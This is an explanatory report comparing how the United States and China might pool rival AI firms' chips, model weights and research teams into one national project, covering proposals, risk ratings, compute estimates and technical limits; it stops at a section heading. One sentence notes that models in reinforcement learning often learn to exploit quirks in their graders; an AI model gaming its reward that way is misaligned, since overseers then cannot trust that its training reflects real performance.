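# Pooling rival firms' compute, model weights and teams into one national AI effort: the United States and China compared

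## What would it mean to pool rival firms into one national AI effort?

Competing companies build the most capable AI systems in both the United States and China. Each trains its own models with its own researchers, on chips it owns or rents. Pooling means putting these chips, models and researchers to work on one shared AI project, which could happen through a lease, agreement, merger or government order. A government might try this if it wanted a single project that was larger or better guarded. In early December 2026 there was no public sign that either government had done so, although several researchers and one commission advising Congress had described or proposed an American version.

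### What there is to pool

A pooled effort would centre on a frontier training run, the months-long computation that produces a model that matches or surpasses the best existing ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that only a few companies could do this, and only once or twice a year, because each run uses a large fraction of a company's computing power.

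That computing power, usually called compute, is the first ingredient, and the term covers both the AI chips a firm can use and the amount of calculation they perform. During training, thousands of chips process different pieces of data at the same time, calculate how the model's internal numbers should change, and exchange those changes before starting the next batch. More chips allow a larger model, more data or a shorter training run. Because firms use different chips, analysts often count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much calculation to train as GPT-2, and another such jump by 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

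Much of the hardware belongs to hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), and some leading labs rent from them. A pooled effort would therefore have to deal with the companies that own the hardware as well as those that develop the models. A chip is also of little use without a matching software stack, the layers of code, from chip drivers to training framework, that let a model train on it.

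Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model. Copying weights is far easier than producing them, so they are the easiest thing to pool and also the easiest to steal. An existing model can help with a new training run by writing and checking training data or by helping engineers with their code. But engineers usually cannot add two firms' weights together to get a better model, because the firms design their models differently.

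The teams' researchers choose the data and the model's design, relying largely on earlier experiments, many of which failed and were never published. Engineers keep the training run going when chips break down or the training becomes unstable. Some of this knowledge is recorded in documents and code, but much of it is known only to staff, who can resign.

### Six forms of pooling

Firms could combine these resources to very different depths. The table starts with the arrangement that costs them least.

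| Form | How it works | What firms give up |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a rival's chips | One developer pays another for time in its data centres and runs its own code there | The owner loses capacity it could have used itself; the tenant has to trust a competitor's hardware and staff |
| Sharing research | Firms exchange methods or test results and go on training separate models | The head start that secrecy gave them |
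| Joint venture | Firms contribute chips, money and staff to a separate body and share the model it trains | Sole control over what they contribute, and any exclusive claim to the result |
| Lead lab | One developer's code and staff run the effort on chips that the others supply | The suppliers lose most of their compute for months, and probably their own next frontier model; the lead lab opens its methods to outsiders |
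| Full merger | One company absorbs the others under a single management | Independence, and with it the right to choose a different research direction |
| State ownership | The government buys or seizes the firms | Ownership itself, for whatever compensation the law provides |

Pooling chips under a lead lab is the biggest departure from ordinary cooperation, because a firm that hands most of its chips to a competitor's training run can't train a frontier model of its own, and its customers may leave. A firm that only rents out spare chips, swaps research or puts part of its staff into a joint venture can still train one, though a smaller one. A large enough lease could give the competitor the same chips, but the owner would set the price, decide how many to lease and get them back when the contract ended.

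State ownership takes the most from shareholders, but it does not necessarily pool anything. The Chinese state owns China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, yet they remain separate companies that compete for customers. If the US government nationalised OpenAI and Anthropic, someone would still have to combine two codebases and two research staffs with different habits.

### Where the proposal came from

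Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work) by 2027 or 2028. He imagined that the labs and cloud companies would form a joint venture with the government, an arrangement closer to defence contracting than to literal nationalisation.

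The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, turned the prediction into a recommendation that November. In its report, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), the commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The comparison suggests a single organisation, but the commission proposed the looser means of long-term government contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Such contracts could pay for a pooled project, but they could just as well pay competitors to keep working separately.

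Later and parallel designs give more detail on how a central project should behave than on how to assemble it. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with an agreed pilot project, scale up investment according to the pilot's results, and only then bring in the remaining frontier projects. He thought building this and the other institutions in his paper might take years or decades. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) analyse a "US National Project", an idea they trace to Aschenbrenner and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, and they treat the national project mainly as a danger. Their research agenda includes the open question of how such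 a project could bring in other developers.

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already centralised development, and takes no position on whether it should. Her report covers what comes next, including rules for pausing and a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject new training runs. She discusses how the government would centralise development only in a footnote on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise orders, allocate goods and sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence. She suggests that a president could use the DPA to direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though she adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible.

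### The arguments for and against

The commission argues that pooling would speed up progress. American chips are now divided among several developers, who repeat many of one another's experiments, and a single project could use those chips for one much larger training run. This only helps if larger runs keep producing better models. Belfield assumes that they will, but concedes that the case for his own proposal would be much weaker if scaling stalled, if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, or if distributed training made concentrated data centres unnecessary. Pooling also has to save more time than it takes to carry out, and none of these authors estimates in any detail how long that would be.

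The security argument rests on firmer evidence, at least as a case for government involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a firm could probably stop criminal syndicates or its own insiders. But an intelligence agency could help five companies guard their data centres without merging them. Pooling would leave fewer places and people to protect, but it would also create one very valuable target. Hastings-Woodhouse herself wants the project's leaders to prepare for sabotage and military threats.

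Then there is oversight. One project is easier to inspect, and to stop, than several companies in a race. Barnett and Scher grant this point, and list central safeguards and limited spread of dangerous capabilities as the two advantages of a national project. Their ratings of four kinds of risk show how far they think those advantages go:

| Risk, as Barnett and Scher rate it | Private development with light regulation | US National Project |
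|---|---|---|
| Misuse | High | Low |
| Loss of control over AI systems | High | High |
| War | Mid | High |
| Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime | Mid | High |

These are the judgements of two authors who oppose both courses, and nobody has measured any of the quantities. They think a national project would keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, but that the race with other countries would continue and leave little room for caution. Hastings-Woodhouse is less pessimistic about oversight, provided somebody designs it in advance. She warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than the status quo would.

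Having a single frontier project would make oversight easier, but it also gives rise to the objection about concentrated power. Whoever controls the project would control everything it produces, and no competitor could offer an alternative or expose a problem. Barnett and Scher list an authoritarian seizure of power among the ways a national project could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans for an "internal power grab" ready before one happens, and her proposed board is partly meant to address that risk. For the board to work, Congress would have to give it binding authority and the president would have to respect that authority.

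A declared national project might also provoke the rival it was meant to beat. Barnett and Scher list an arms race as its main drawback, and the Chinese government would have good reason to see a "Manhattan Project" for AI as a bid for military dominance. Gibbons (2026) objects more broadly in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

Competition's most powerful supporter is President Trump. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth when he announced plans for an AI task force in September 2026. A forced merger would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Another argument for competition is that when several labs pursue different methods, one can be wrong without holding up the whole country. Hastings-Woodhouse applies the same reasoning within her central project,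 where she would give each line of safety research its own team because nobody yet knows which will succeed.

Supporters of state ownership do not always want a faster national project. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues from the American left for expropriating AI companies, which he regards as a dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. He wants to take the technology away from its owners, whereas the commission wanted to help the same companies move faster. The two camps would therefore agree on very little once the government held the shares.

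### Where things stood in early December 2026

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the American programme that most resembles a pooled effort, at least superficially. It links the Department of Energy's national laboratories, with their supercomputers and scientific data, to partner AI companies. The companies join through cooperative research agreements and similar arrangements, and the order requires the energy secretary to set policies on who owns and may license the resulting intellectual property. These provisions assume separate companies with separate property. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column and therefore a weak source for a figure, puts the developers' commitments to the mission at $2.4 billion in compute. Even if that is right, the companies are offering computing time for science, not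 handing over their chips to train a competitor's model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 brought rival firms closer together on safety procedures, not on pooling their resources. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Two of the largest owners of compute therefore did not join even a voluntary pledge.

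The accord keeps the companies separate. Its signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company promises its own internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies will not share a government-appointed auditor. They do agree to meet and develop shared standards and best practices, which is a narrow form of sharing research.

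Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other senior officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Trump described the Force's task as coordinating "the effort of the Federal Government" and its dealings with AI companies and other groups. The statement gives the Force no role in running or combining the companies. Senator Mark Warner complained at the time that nobody knew what authority the new leadership role would carry.

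The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The Force's members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that they discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, and that Clayton became co-leader of a working group on the accord. On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories and agreed on dates, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). Each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and would aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. None of the reported commitments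 involved sharing chips, weights or staff.

Unlike the commission's, the companies' own calls for cooperation that autumn were meant to let all the rivals slow down together. Townhall recounts that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", and that Amodei followed with an essay in favour of slower gains in capability. A pooled training run would require the same people to cooperate on speeding up.

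In China, the state carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) were building their own AI data centres. This put more compute under state control, while developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek continued to train separate models.

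## What would each country gain from pooling compute, weights and know-how?

Chips are the easiest of the three resources to add up. The gain from pooling them equals the country's total divided by what its largest developer already has. If five developers held equal shares of the total, a pooled project would have five times the compute of any one of them. If one developer held 80 percent, pooling would increase its compute by only a quarter. Deciding which chips to count is difficult, because companies use many of them to answer customers' questions, choose adverts or serve cloud tenants that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

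### Who owns and who uses American chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them, mostly from hyperscalers, so a count of owners looks very different from a count of users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them, publishes both. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, and the five largest American hyperscalers together held over 70 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five American developers were using at the same date for research, training and customers:

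| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had. If Google DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its estimated range, it would be the largest developer, and pooling all five would give it only 2.8 times its own compute.

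A government could also add the hyperscalers' chips that the developers don't already use. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million, assuming that a chip goes into service three months after its sale. At Epoch AI's estimate of 71 percent, the five hyperscalers' share would be about 11.4 million, or 6.5 times OpenAI's compute. That figure includes some chips in data centres abroad but leaves out smaller American owners such as the cloud company CoreWeave.

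Most of the difference between 6.1 million and 11.4 million is chips already used for other work. Epoch AI notes that Google expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, and the rest has to cover both DeepMind and Google's recommendation systems. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that roughly half of Meta's chips ran the systems that choose posts and adverts, although Meta has since moved more of its compute to frontier AI. To pool everything, a government would have to break cloud contracts and damage the advertising businesses that paid for the chips.

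Even the developers' own 6.1 million chips include some that serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If each of the five developers kept half its chips for customers, the pool would have about 3.1 million left for research and training. That is 3.5 times as many as OpenAI uses for research and training, but only 1.8 times OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI could roughly double its research compute without any rival's chips if it stopped serving customers.

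These multiples are less impressive when compared with how fast the companies grow on their own. OpenAI's compute rose about 4.5-fold during 2025, so a gain of 3.5 times was worth around ten months of growth at that pace. The gain will also shrink if the leaders pull away from everyone else. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, expand a third faster than the world as a whole, and reach about 80 percent within five years. The larger of the two would then hold at least 40 percent, so pooling every AI chip in the world could give it no more than 2.5 times its own compute.

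Rental deals already give AI developers access to rivals' compute, which is part of what pooling would provide. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that can afford such a deal can use a competitor's chips without a government order.

### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

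In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the United States could carry out a single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. This assumes that the government pools private companies' compute and that spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo program did at its peak. The run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training and about 500 times as much as that of xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025.

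They checked the figure by two methods. The first started from Apollo's peak share of GDP, about 0.8 percent, which would now be $244 billion a year. They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80 percent going on hardware and computing power per dollar improving by 30 percent a year. Running those chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, would give 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second method started from Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected further purchases of about $230 billion a year, which came to 27 million H100-equivalents. They thought these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation, the total would be nearer 1.8 × 10²⁹, so the headline figure is safer to use.

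Both methods include several years of new chips, so neither isolates the gain from pooling. Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The largest training run would grow by the same factor if the project used the same share of its chips for that run as companies do now. They expected this to bring larger models forward by about a year. The end-2025 figures are consistent with their estimate, since pooling the five developers' compute gives 3.5 times OpenAI's, and adding the hyperscalers' other chips raises that to 6.5 times.

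Berg and Ho's chip count now looks too low. American companies' 71 percent share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is about 14 million, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world capacity has since been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, American companies passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year earlier than Berg and Ho projected. The comparison is a little unfair because they left out Google's own chips, called TPUs. If only Nvidia's chips are counted, the date would be early 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that there would be 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027. At the current growth rate, the world would reach that number around September 2027.

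Public money would also make less difference than it would have in 2025. Goldman Sachs projects that five American hyperscalers will invest roughly $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). That is three times the Apollo-sized budget. The companies are already spending on the scale that Berg and Ho imagined for a national project, so a government's remaining contribution would be to consolidate their resources.

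The estimate of electricity demand has held up worst. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They thought the project could get this power by claiming gas plants already planned for 2027 and using the DPA to give its orders priority. But OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at that ratio 27 million would need about 29 gigawatts. Even a fleet of only Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would need around 22 gigawatts, based on the power figures in Epoch AI's documentation. Part of the discrepancy arises because Berg and Ho assumed 40 percent utilisation when calculating power, whereas a data centre has to be able to supply its chips at full draw. More efficient chips will narrow the gap by the end of 2027, but a single site for the whole run now seems very unlikely.

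Berg and Ho acknowledge several other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it would also cut off Nvidia's supply of chips. Larger training runs require a series of smaller test runs first, and these can't all be done at once, even with extra chips. They suggest that such tests help explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected and needed far more human effort.

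### Why the estimates for China differ

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 15 percent, and many of them credit Epoch AI. The differences come mostly from what each figure includes.

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives the United States 75 percent of AI compute and China 15 percent. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports nearly the same split. Both sets of figures come from Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters, which classifies each cluster by the country where it is located. The anonymous dashboard *US vs China* estimates that the database covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. The 15 percent is therefore China's share of the clusters that researchers found, not of all clusters.

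The lower figure is Epoch AI's sales-based estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of all leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers owned. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. It leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, as well as smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

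In October 2026 Epoch AI added a count based on customs records and Chinese production. By that count, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records can reveal some chips that sales figures assign to other countries. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The American share of new compute was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, up from 60–63 percent a year between 2022 and 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data.

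ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took the broadest approach and tried to count every chip Chinese companies could use. In April 2026 it estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide, and its closeness to the old 15 percent figure is a coincidence.

| Estimate | What it covers | China's share |
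|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, clusters | Known large clusters, by location | About 15% |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Sales of leading chips to Chinese companies, without smuggled or rented chips | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Customs records and Chinese production, 2022 to mid-2026 | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese chips and chips rented abroad | About 14% |

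Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had about 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. Court cases and press investigations into chips that left legal supply chains suggested about 530,000, after an allowance for undetected shipments. Reports on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales suggested about 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether investigators detect a tenth of the trade or most of it.

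Rented chips create a different problem because they can be counted toward either country. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a large cluster in Malaysia that belongs to Oracle. Epoch AI's owner count assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so it treats the cluster as American, while ChinaTalk counts it as compute available to China. ChinaTalk's median estimate for all chips rented abroad was just over 1 million H100-equivalents, which it describes as the most uncertain part of its total.

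ChinaTalk's figures for rented and smuggled chips could both be wrong by a wide margin, but its total for chips inside China is close to Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk estimates 460,000 H100-equivalents of legal imports, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China, or 1.8 million in all. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about 2 million. A second ChinaTalk article, which estimates demand, also reached 2.8 million with rented chips included, but it adds little support for that figure. It could account for only 558,000 H100-equivalents of actual need, and reached 2.8 million by assuming that just 20 percent of the country's chips were working at any given moment.

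### A pooled China against one American company

If Beijing had pooled every AI chip in China at the end of 2025, its project would have had 1.8 to 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI alone. Adding all the rented chips would have given it 1.6 times OpenAI's compute, but less than half the combined compute of the five American developers. The comparison with OpenAI favors China because it assumes that no Chinese chips would still serve customers, while OpenAI divides its chips between customers and research.

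China's position had probably worsened by late 2026. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. That third was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 3.6 million. Epoch AI cites forecasts of electricity use that suggest a roughly fourfold increase in OpenAI's compute during 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents. If those forecasts are right, the frontier-grade compute available to China, including rented chips, will be about half of OpenAI's compute.

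The rented third may not last either. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre where Chinese companies can use more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it strictly. Even without the rule, the rented chips would be the hardest to bring into a Chinese national project, because Beijing can't command the owners of data centres in places like Malaysia.

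It is harder to estimate how much pooling would multiply the compute of China's largest developer, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far. If that developer had a fifth of the 2.8 million, it would be a little smaller than SpaceXAI, and pooling would give it five times as much compute. If it had a tenth, pooling would give it ten times as much. China's individual sites are small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China could well gain proportionally more than the United States, though from a much smaller base.

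Counting chips in H100-equivalents distorts these comparisons somewhat. The unit measures peak 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory, which matters a great deal when a model is answering questions. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power and a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk converts China's 1.5 million H20s into just 224,000 H100-equivalents, although it thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at serving a finished model. A pooled project would find H20s more useful for running models that write or grade training data than for the main training run. The unit could overstate the value of Huawei's chips, because they may perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

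If both governments pooled their firms' resources, the balance between the countries would stay at roughly seven to one in America's favour. China would benefit most if it pooled while American companies kept competing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so even then China's advantage would be temporary.

### Why two models' weights don't add up

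A project with twice as many chips can do about twice as much calculation, but pooling two companies' weights only gives it two separate models. Averaging the weights fails even in the rare case where both companies chose the same design.

Averaging the weights of two rivals' models fails because a neural network can store the same ability in many different arrangements. For example, one company's model might have a unit in position 1 that responds to plural nouns and a unit in position 2 that responds to negation. A rival's model might have the same two units in the opposite order, because its training started from different random numbers. Each model works because its later layers were trained to use its own order. If an engineer averages the weights position by position, both units in the new model will respond half to plurals and half to negation, and the later layers can't separate the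 two signals. The same mixing occurs across billions of weights, so the resulting model produces gibberish.

Averaging can work when the models share a starting checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from earlier in training. If a team makes several copies of one checkpoint and trains each briefly on different material, the units mostly stay in the same positions, and the average often performs better than any single copy. Researchers have also tried reordering one network's units to match another's before averaging them, with some success on small networks. But reordering only works if the two networks' layers match in number and size.

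A pooled project would therefore probably build on one model and use the others as teachers. In distillation, a new model (the student) trains on the answers of an existing one (the teacher). The two can have completely different designs, because the student needs only the teacher's output. The student can learn more if it also trains on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Companies generally don't show customers all of these probabilities, but anyone with the weights can generate them.

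The best available estimate of the value of distillation comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, as reported by Heffernan. The institute calculated that the roughly sixteenfold US advantage in training compute should produce a 13-month lead in capability, and estimated that Chinese labs recover about half of that lead by distilling American models. The estimate is second-hand and depends on a model of how compute turns into capability. China's embassy has called accusations of distillation against one lab, Moonshot AI, entirely unfounded. Even if the estimate is right, it measures what laggards gain from leaders. Companies at about the same level would gain less from one another, mainly in areas where one of them is clearly ahead, such as coding or mathematics.

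A project could also keep the models separate and use them together. In an ensemble, several models answer the same question, and a vote or another model selects the final answer. This tends to improve accuracy because different models make different mistakes, but each answer takes several times as much compute. A rival's model can also serve as a grader during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A model in training often learns to exploit quirks in its grader, and exploiting several unrelated graders at once is harder. The benefit is smaller if the graders learned from the same internet text and have the same weaknesses.

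Much of this is already possible in China because many leading labs, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Z.ai and Moonshot, publish their weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 soon after the model's launch in July 2026. A Chinese competitor can download these models and distil them, fine-tune them or use them as graders without permission. Labs that start from the same published checkpoint can also average the weights they end up with. A government order to share weights would therefore add little beyond the models companies have kept private.

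However, open release pools only the finished model, normally without the training data, the full training code or the checkpoints saved during training. It also hasn't made the labs interchangeable. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, describes them as specialists: Qwen has the largest ecosystem of users, DeepSeek competes on performance for the price, and ByteDance is strongest in media.

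An order to share weights would change more in the United States than in China, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret. Even so, sharing the weights would help the project less than sharing the companies' chips. The companies can already study one another's models as paying customers, within the terms of service, and much of the added benefit of having the weights would be the freedom to distil the models without restrictions.

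### What rivals could teach one another

Know-how is the hardest of the three resources to value, and it could be worth more than the weights. Rivals could share their data recipes, which specify the texts and exercises used in training, their proportions and their order. A model's finished weights don't reveal the recipe, though distillation can copy some of its effects. Rivals could also share the code that keeps thousands of chips working together and restarts a run after a chip fails. Records of failed experiments may be the most useful, because a team that knows an idea has failed elsewhere can spend its time on a different one.

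The public evidence of duplicated work is indirect. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. It sees the same pattern at other labs. Since the companies are building similar products by similar methods, many of these experiments must overlap. But the companies don't disclose what they test, so outsiders can't say how many.

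As a rough estimate, if five companies spend the same amount on experiments, and half of each company's experiments repeat work that the other four are also doing, a pooled project could run the shared half once instead of five times and save 40 percent of the total. The same chips could then support about 1.7 times as many different experiments. This gain is useful but smaller than the gain from pooling the chips themselves, and 50 percent is probably a high estimate of the overlap. Some repetition is also worth keeping, because a method that fails in one company's model may work in another's, and a second team can catch the first team's mistakes.

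Sharing know-how might save more time than sharing compute. The test runs that Berg and Ho worry about have to happen partly in sequence, because each result determines what to try next. If a rival has already run a test at the same scale, sharing its notes could save weeks and would take almost no compute. The notes would be most useful if the two teams had similar models and hardware.

For that reason China may have the most to gain from sharing experience with its own chips. Most AI engineers learned on Nvidia hardware, and training a large model on chips from Huawei or another Chinese company means solving problems that few people have faced before. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether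 that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Meituan's engineers have code and experience that every other Chinese developer needs, and sharing them would help a competitor more than another set of downloadable weights would.

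## Can clusters with different chips and software train one model?

Engineers have trained single models on mixed chips and across distant data centres, but the published experiments on mixed chips and slow links are far smaller than a frontier training run. Training is harder to spread out than most computing. A server can answer customers' questions on its own, but chips training a model together exchange results every few seconds, so one slow chip or connection can hold up the rest.

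### How thousands of chips share one training run

In each training step, the model predicts the next word throughout a batch of text, and the software measures the error. It then calculates a gradient for every weight, a number that indicates how to change that weight to reduce the error, and updates the weights before the next step. A single chip would need thousands of years to train a frontier model and doesn't have the memory to hold one, so engineers divide the work among many chips in three ways. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes combining all three as the most common approach for large models.

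Data parallelism divides the training text between groups of chips, each of which holds a full copy of the model. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, so that every copy makes the same change. Without this exchange, the copies would become different models.

Tensor parallelism divides the calculations within each layer of the model. Every chip multiplies its own part of a large table of weights, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next calculation begins. Each layer needs two such exchanges just to produce a prediction, so the 96-layer model in the Shanghai experiments needs 192. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through optical fibre. A model split this way between the east and west coasts of the United States would lose almost four seconds per prediction to travel time alone. Engineers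 normally keep tensor parallelism inside one server or rack.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of a model to different groups of chips. The first group processes a small piece of the batch, passes its output to the second group, and starts on the next piece. Less data moves between groups than in tensor parallelism, so the connection between them can be slower. But the later groups sit idle at the start of each batch, and the slowest group limits the speed of the whole pipeline.

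Suppose two firms connect their clusters and use data parallelism, with each cluster processing half the batch. The first takes 10 seconds and the second takes 15. Because they have to average their gradients before either can continue, every step takes 15 seconds, and the first cluster is idle for a third of that time. If engineers instead give the first cluster 60 percent of the batch and the second 40 percent, both finish in 12 seconds. The first cluster would need 20 seconds to process the whole batch alone, so adding the second saves time with either split. But if the second cluster needed 25 seconds for half the batch, an equal split would be slower than using the first cluster alone.

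### Four software stacks

Rebalancing works only if both clusters can run the same training program. Each major chip family has its own software, and the layers closest to the chip are the least interchangeable.

| Chips | Software closest to the chip | Usual framework for writing models | Software for exchanges between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | CUDA, a programming platform with libraries of fast routines | PyTorch | NCCL |
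| Google TPUs | XLA, a compiler that turns a whole model into instructions for the chip | JAX | Built into XLA |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron, which includes a compiler and libraries | PyTorch or JAX | Neuron's own library |
| Huawei Ascend | CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA | Huawei's MindSpore, or PyTorch through an adapter | HCCL |

PyTorch can run on all four families in some form, so a researcher's description of a model may transfer with few changes, but the parts that make it train quickly usually don't. In the United States, the largest divide is between Google's TPUs and the Nvidia chips that most other companies use. In China, the divides are between Nvidia's chips and those of domestic vendors, each of which has its own software stack.

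### What it takes to move a training run

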